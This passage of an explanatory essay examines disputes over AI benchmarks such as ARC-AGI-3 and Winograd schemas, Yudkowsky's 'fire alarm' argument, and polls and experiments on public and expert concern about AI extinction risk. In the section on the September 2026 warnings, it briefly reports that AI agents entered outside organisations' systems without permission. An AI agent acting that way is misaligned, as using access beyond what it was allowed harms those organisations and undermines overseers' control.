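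Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even models that solved a game would need many more moves than people. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. So the benchmark's designers also underestimated how well a model would do on it.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming" that Astra was generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize also thinks that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the benchmark in the standard set-up, where Astra scored no more than a third of the available points.

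### Moved standards and poor proxies

When people dismiss a test that a machine has just passed, they may have moved the standard because they dislike the result, or the test may have measured something easier than intelligence. It's hard to tell which from what they say afterwards, since someone who dislikes the result and someone with a fair objection could both say "it was only a pronoun test". It helps to check whether they said beforehand what passing would prove.

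Supporters of the Winograd schemas said in advance that passing would show common sense. When systems passed, they changed their standard, and they openly admit that their original claim was wrong. That is better than pretending they had never believed it, but their mistake is also a reason to be cautious about the tests they propose next. They now suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it.

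Others had doubted the test from the start. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas without making progress on understanding. He may have learned from experience, because in 1979 he had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the designers in 2012 whether a passing score alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

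Hofstadter could therefore dismiss the 90.1% score in 2019 without changing his standard. But he was only partly right about how programs would score well. He expected tricks aimed at one narrow kind of problem, but GPT-2 got 70.7% as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Philosophers who reject the 2025 Turing test result for Searle's or Block's reasons aren't moving the standard either, because those objections are more than 40 years old. Someone who had cited chatbots' failures at the Turing test as proof that machines can't think, and who now calls the test a parlour game, would be moving the standard.

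ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. If so, its caution about Astra is consistent with its earlier position. It treats the ability to pass the benchmark as necessary for general intelligence, but not sufficient. Similarly, a learner driver may have to parallel park to get a licence, but parking alone isn't enough.

ARC Prize also raises its standard openly, replacing its benchmark with a harder one as models improve. It says it is measuring the remaining gap between people and machines. Presumably the gap closes when nobody can invent a task that ordinary people learn easily and machines don't. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't set a target score in advance.

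Checking earlier statements also has limits, because most people never write down what would convince them, and a clear statement can still be wrong, as with the Winograd schemas. It can show whether someone changed their standard, but not whether the new standard is better.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will convince everyone in time that such intelligence is near. He began with a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it.

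Smoke is already good evidence of a fire, so in Yudkowsky's view a fire alarm mainly lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it too, and nobody feels silly for leaving. He expected no such signal for general machine intelligence. He thought respected researchers would keep saying it was decades away until very late, and would see each new achievement as one more narrow success.

He also described a conference panel from early 2017 whose members mostly agreed that general AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much less confidently than before. One said that no system would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. This was correct, but only just. GPT-2 set a record of 70.7% around the end of the two years, and RoBERTa passed 90% in November 2019.

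The later history of these tests fits Yudkowsky's argument. Machines reached near-human scores on the schemas, won Turing's game and almost completed ARC-AGI-3, and each time informed people disagreed about what the result meant. But his argument is hard to refute, because there will nearly always be someone who isn't impressed. It also doesn't show how close general machine intelligence is, because people would disagree in much the same way if it were 50 years off.

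His question to the panel is more useful than the argument about alarms, and Gwern asked doubters for something similar after GPT-3. A researcher could have written in 2017 that she would move her predicted date for general AI ten years earlier if any system reached 90% on the schemas before 2020. She would then have had to revise her prediction in November 2019, six months before GPT-3, whatever her colleagues thought of the test.

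## What the warnings did to public and expert attention

Yudkowsky thought no event would convince everyone in time that general machine intelligence was near, but warnings could still have made more people worry about AI. To make sense of the evidence, we need to separate agreement, priority and action. Someone can agree that AI might wipe out humanity, rank it below the cost of housing, and never write to a politician about it. Pollsters mostly measure agreement, which takes respondents no effort.

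The best-known warnings came soon after ChatGPT, the product that made most people notice AI, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed to public worry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed it.

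### Attention after the 2023 statements

Governments clearly noticed the warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public debate, recalls that the danger of extinction came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. The British government then held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The editors of Nature thought the subject was getting too much attention and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The order of events doesn't prove that the warnings caused this attention, but ChatGPT plainly couldn't wipe anyone out, and it's hard to see why officials would have begun discussing extinction within months of its release if nobody had raised the subject.

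Public concern about AI ending the human race changed little between April and November 2023. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about this, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When it repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November, after the May statement and the summit, the figures were 18% and 25%. The total fell from 46% to 43%, which suggests that the statement didn't frighten a large part of the public for long, though concern could have risen briefly in June and faded by November. The comparison can't show what effect the March letter had, because both polls came after it.

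In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at internet searches over the same period and afterwards. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both statements and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides by people who had confided in chatbots, including the teenager Adam Raine. That timing suggests a concrete incident drew more interest than two years of warnings.

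Search data can miss a lot of public attention, though. Few frightened people would type "AI extinction", and someone who had read about the May statement might have searched for a signatory's name instead. Charts of search trends also usually show interest as a share of its highest point, so a large peak in 2025 could make a modest rise in 2023 hard to see.

There are some signs that AI products affected public concern. In YouGov's spring 2023 research, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This difference doesn't show what caused the concern. Using the tools may have made people worry, but frequent users probably also read more news about AI, including the warnings.

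Longer trends have the same problem. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) covers polls by the Pew Research Center. Among Americans under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Those five years include the release of ChatGPT, the statements, the summer's incidents and much talk about jobs. The most common fear in Pew's results was about work, with 71% of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

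### What people agreed with in 2023

Most Americans accepted the May statement when pollsters showed it to them. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the results:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
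|---|---|
| other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| people will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| the idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that AI should not have the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone with that opinion might still support strict rules for AI, so the 26% who disagreed probably include some people who were worried about it. The 59% who agreed probably also include people who don't think AI belongs on the same level as nuclear war. They may have read "alongside" to mean only that AI should be somewhere on the list.

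Only about a fifth of those who disagreed said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Rethink Priorities was struck that many of them felt no need to explain why we shouldn't prepare now for a future danger. One person said they had written a school paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and nothing had happened in the 39 years since.

An earlier poll shows how much the answers depend on the question. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) questioned 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. Its results look very different from those YouGov got that same spring:

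| What the pollster asked | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% at least somewhat |
| Is AI likely to cause extinction? (no time limit) | YouGov | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Is AI likely to cause extinction within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Is AI likely to cause extinction within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
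| What is the most likely cause of extinction? | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| Do you worry about AI in daily life? | Rethink Priorities | 28% at least a fair amount |
| Do you support a pause on some AI research? | Rethink Priorities | 51% yes, 25% no |

A campaigner could use real polls in this table to claim that almost half the country fears extinction, and an AI company could use them to claim that 4% do. Much of the gap comes from the time limit, since a person who thinks AI might end humanity in 300 years should answer "likely" to one question and "not likely" to the next two. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the respondent thinks extinction would be terrible, thinks it's probable, or worries about it often.

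Support for a pause was much higher than daily worry about AI, which makes sense if people saw a pause as a precaution with little downside. YouGov had found even more support, between 58% and 61%. In one version of its question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed.

Even naming AI in the question may change the answer. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were, slightly fewer than in either of the 2023 polls about AI. Because AI is a technology, the share should have been at least as high. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but people may not have thought of AI until a pollster mentioned it. In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

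### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used experiments to test the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a warning, so they can rule out that something else changed people's minds, which polls taken before and after a warning can't do.

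They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was, or how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings on average, compared with the control group:

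| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential disaster (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

If the warnings had distracted people, most of the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and that result was slightly positive when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential disaster.

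The experiments are good causal evidence about how a few headlines affect an individual reader, but weaker evidence about governments, which were Stilgoe's main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that they count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that they don't settle what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. It also cites other researchers who argue that the agendas of influential institutions make documented harms less visible. That could be true even if the experimental findings are correct.

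A smaller study also found that reading about catastrophe changes people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They found little or no effect. To check that one session could change anyone's mind at all, they had 97 of the 815 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers instead. This group's answers shifted substantially after the reading.

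Warnings changed opinions in experiments, but YouGov's figures stayed flat through 2023. Participants in these studies answered soon after reading, so the effect may fade with time. Most people may also never have read the warnings. If a fifth of the population saw headlines like those in the first experiment, and each person's answer moved by 0.28 on the five-point scale, the national average would move by less than 0.06, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll.

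### Concern without mobilisation

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people are concerned about AI but argue that warnings about extinction have failed to get the public to act. They report that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that politicians can ignore public opinion on an issue that ranks so low and listen to lobbyists instead.

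That October they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

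The test forces people to choose, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The result shows that the extinction messages were relatively weak, not that they had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people more concerned about extinction, but people could still find a message about their children more compelling. The wording of single messages also affected the results, as one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

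More importantly, people in the test only had to pick a message as a good reason to sign a petition, which is much easier than signing one. A better test would send each message to a different random group, with a link to a real petition, and count the signatures. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

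Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that the warnings failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. These are all known tendencies, but the message test can't show which of them, if any, explains the result. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, including the Seismic Foundation, so they have a reason to look for a message that works. This arguably makes it more notable that they advise against the warning that had moved them personally.

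### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning reached far more people than most such warnings. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he posted on 9 September that he had left Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post received more than 125 million views, though a view only means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

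Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models don't threaten humanity's survival, but that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling much more capable ones.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Coxon called such incidents "warning shots". His post may have spread so widely because readers had already heard about the incidents, and the incidents may have seemed more alarming once an insider had explained them. Even a complete record of news coverage couldn't fully separate these two effects.

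Several polls followed within weeks:

- Politico's pollster questioned 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.
- CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more about people using models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the general preference was to slow it down.
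- Quinnipiac University Poll reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

News reports can lump these answers together. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says in its summary that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". By The Blaze's figures, 26% chose that answer, and 63% chose it or a higher level of risk.

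The difference between YouGov's 46% in April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% may not be due to the warnings. The two pollsters used different questions and samples, and changes of that kind produced gaps just as large within a single month in 2023. Support for a pause was 48% in Politico's poll, slightly lower than Rethink Priorities' 51% and well below YouGov's 58–61% three years earlier. The wording differed here too, so support may not have fallen, but these results are a reason to doubt that September's warnings created a new majority for stopping.

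YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the best comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Those figures were 61% and 44% by September 2026. Neither the warnings nor the incidents can easily explain this split alone, because conservatives could read about both. Each group may be following its politicians. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, notes that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence that month, and that President Trump rejected the idea.

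Results from other polls differ on how much party matters. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow party lines, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in general. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

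All these results show only what people thought after the warnings. To measure the effect of Coxon's post, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question in June, August and mid-September. The warnings did influence what pollsters asked about. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its results as a response to that week's series of warnings.

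There is less evidence on whether the warnings led to action. The Blaze says the Anthropic employees' warnings prompted Amodei to write in favour of a slowdown. His essay did come after the warnings, but he had feared a race between companies since at least 2017 and may have planned to write it anyway. In a discussion at The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, one participant asked what would make AI matter more to voters and worried that the answer was "a crisis".

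### Surveys of experts

Expert surveys differ even more than public polls:

| Survey | What experts were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | How likely is an outcome as bad as extinction? | about 40% said more than 10% |
| survey in Stanford's 2023 AI Index | Could AI cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
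| Field, 2025 | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| University College London | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

The AI Impacts row and the two rows dated 2025 come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which summarises the AI Impacts survey and reports Field's own survey. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, quotes the Stanford figure. The last row comes from *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, for which Karanam sorted the answers by hand.

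A single researcher could fit all of these results if she saw a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, thought her colleagues should take that risk seriously, and worried most about fake news. AI Impacts would count her among the less worried majority, Field would count her in his 77%, and Karanam would put her among those most concerned about misinformation. The surveys would therefore give three different impressions of the same views.

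Karanam concludes that extinction isn't what worries AI researchers, based on a survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, with 3,718 answers analysed. That is fair as a statement about priority, but the open question produced about 50 categories, and even the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6%. Misinformation had 8.8% and jobs 7.1%, so the same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't worried about unemployment either. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety and 1% humanity's loss of power. Together with the 3.4% for extinction, these add up to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

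Field's results show how people can agree that AI's risks deserve concern and still give them low priority. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks are overstated, at least 20% must have held both views. The two views can be consistent, because a risk can be real and still be exaggerated. Field also found that 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about.

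His sample is small. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied (about 10%), and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. He also recruited most of the AI safety researchers through a fellowship in the field. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, and even if they all agreed, so did about 75% of the others.

Field also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned, and suggests that communication should begin by explaining those concepts. That would work if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so Field could have found this even if explanations change no one's mind.

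It is also unclear whether the warnings of 2023 changed experts' estimates. Hoes and Gilardi cite Grace's first survey, from 2016, for a median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, so researchers as a group already saw a real risk before GPT-2 existed. By the time of her group's survey in autumn 2023, researchers had seen the public statements as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and any change in their estimates could have come from any of these. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier. The products probably influenced that shift more than the statements did, since neither statement contained new evidence about what machines could do.
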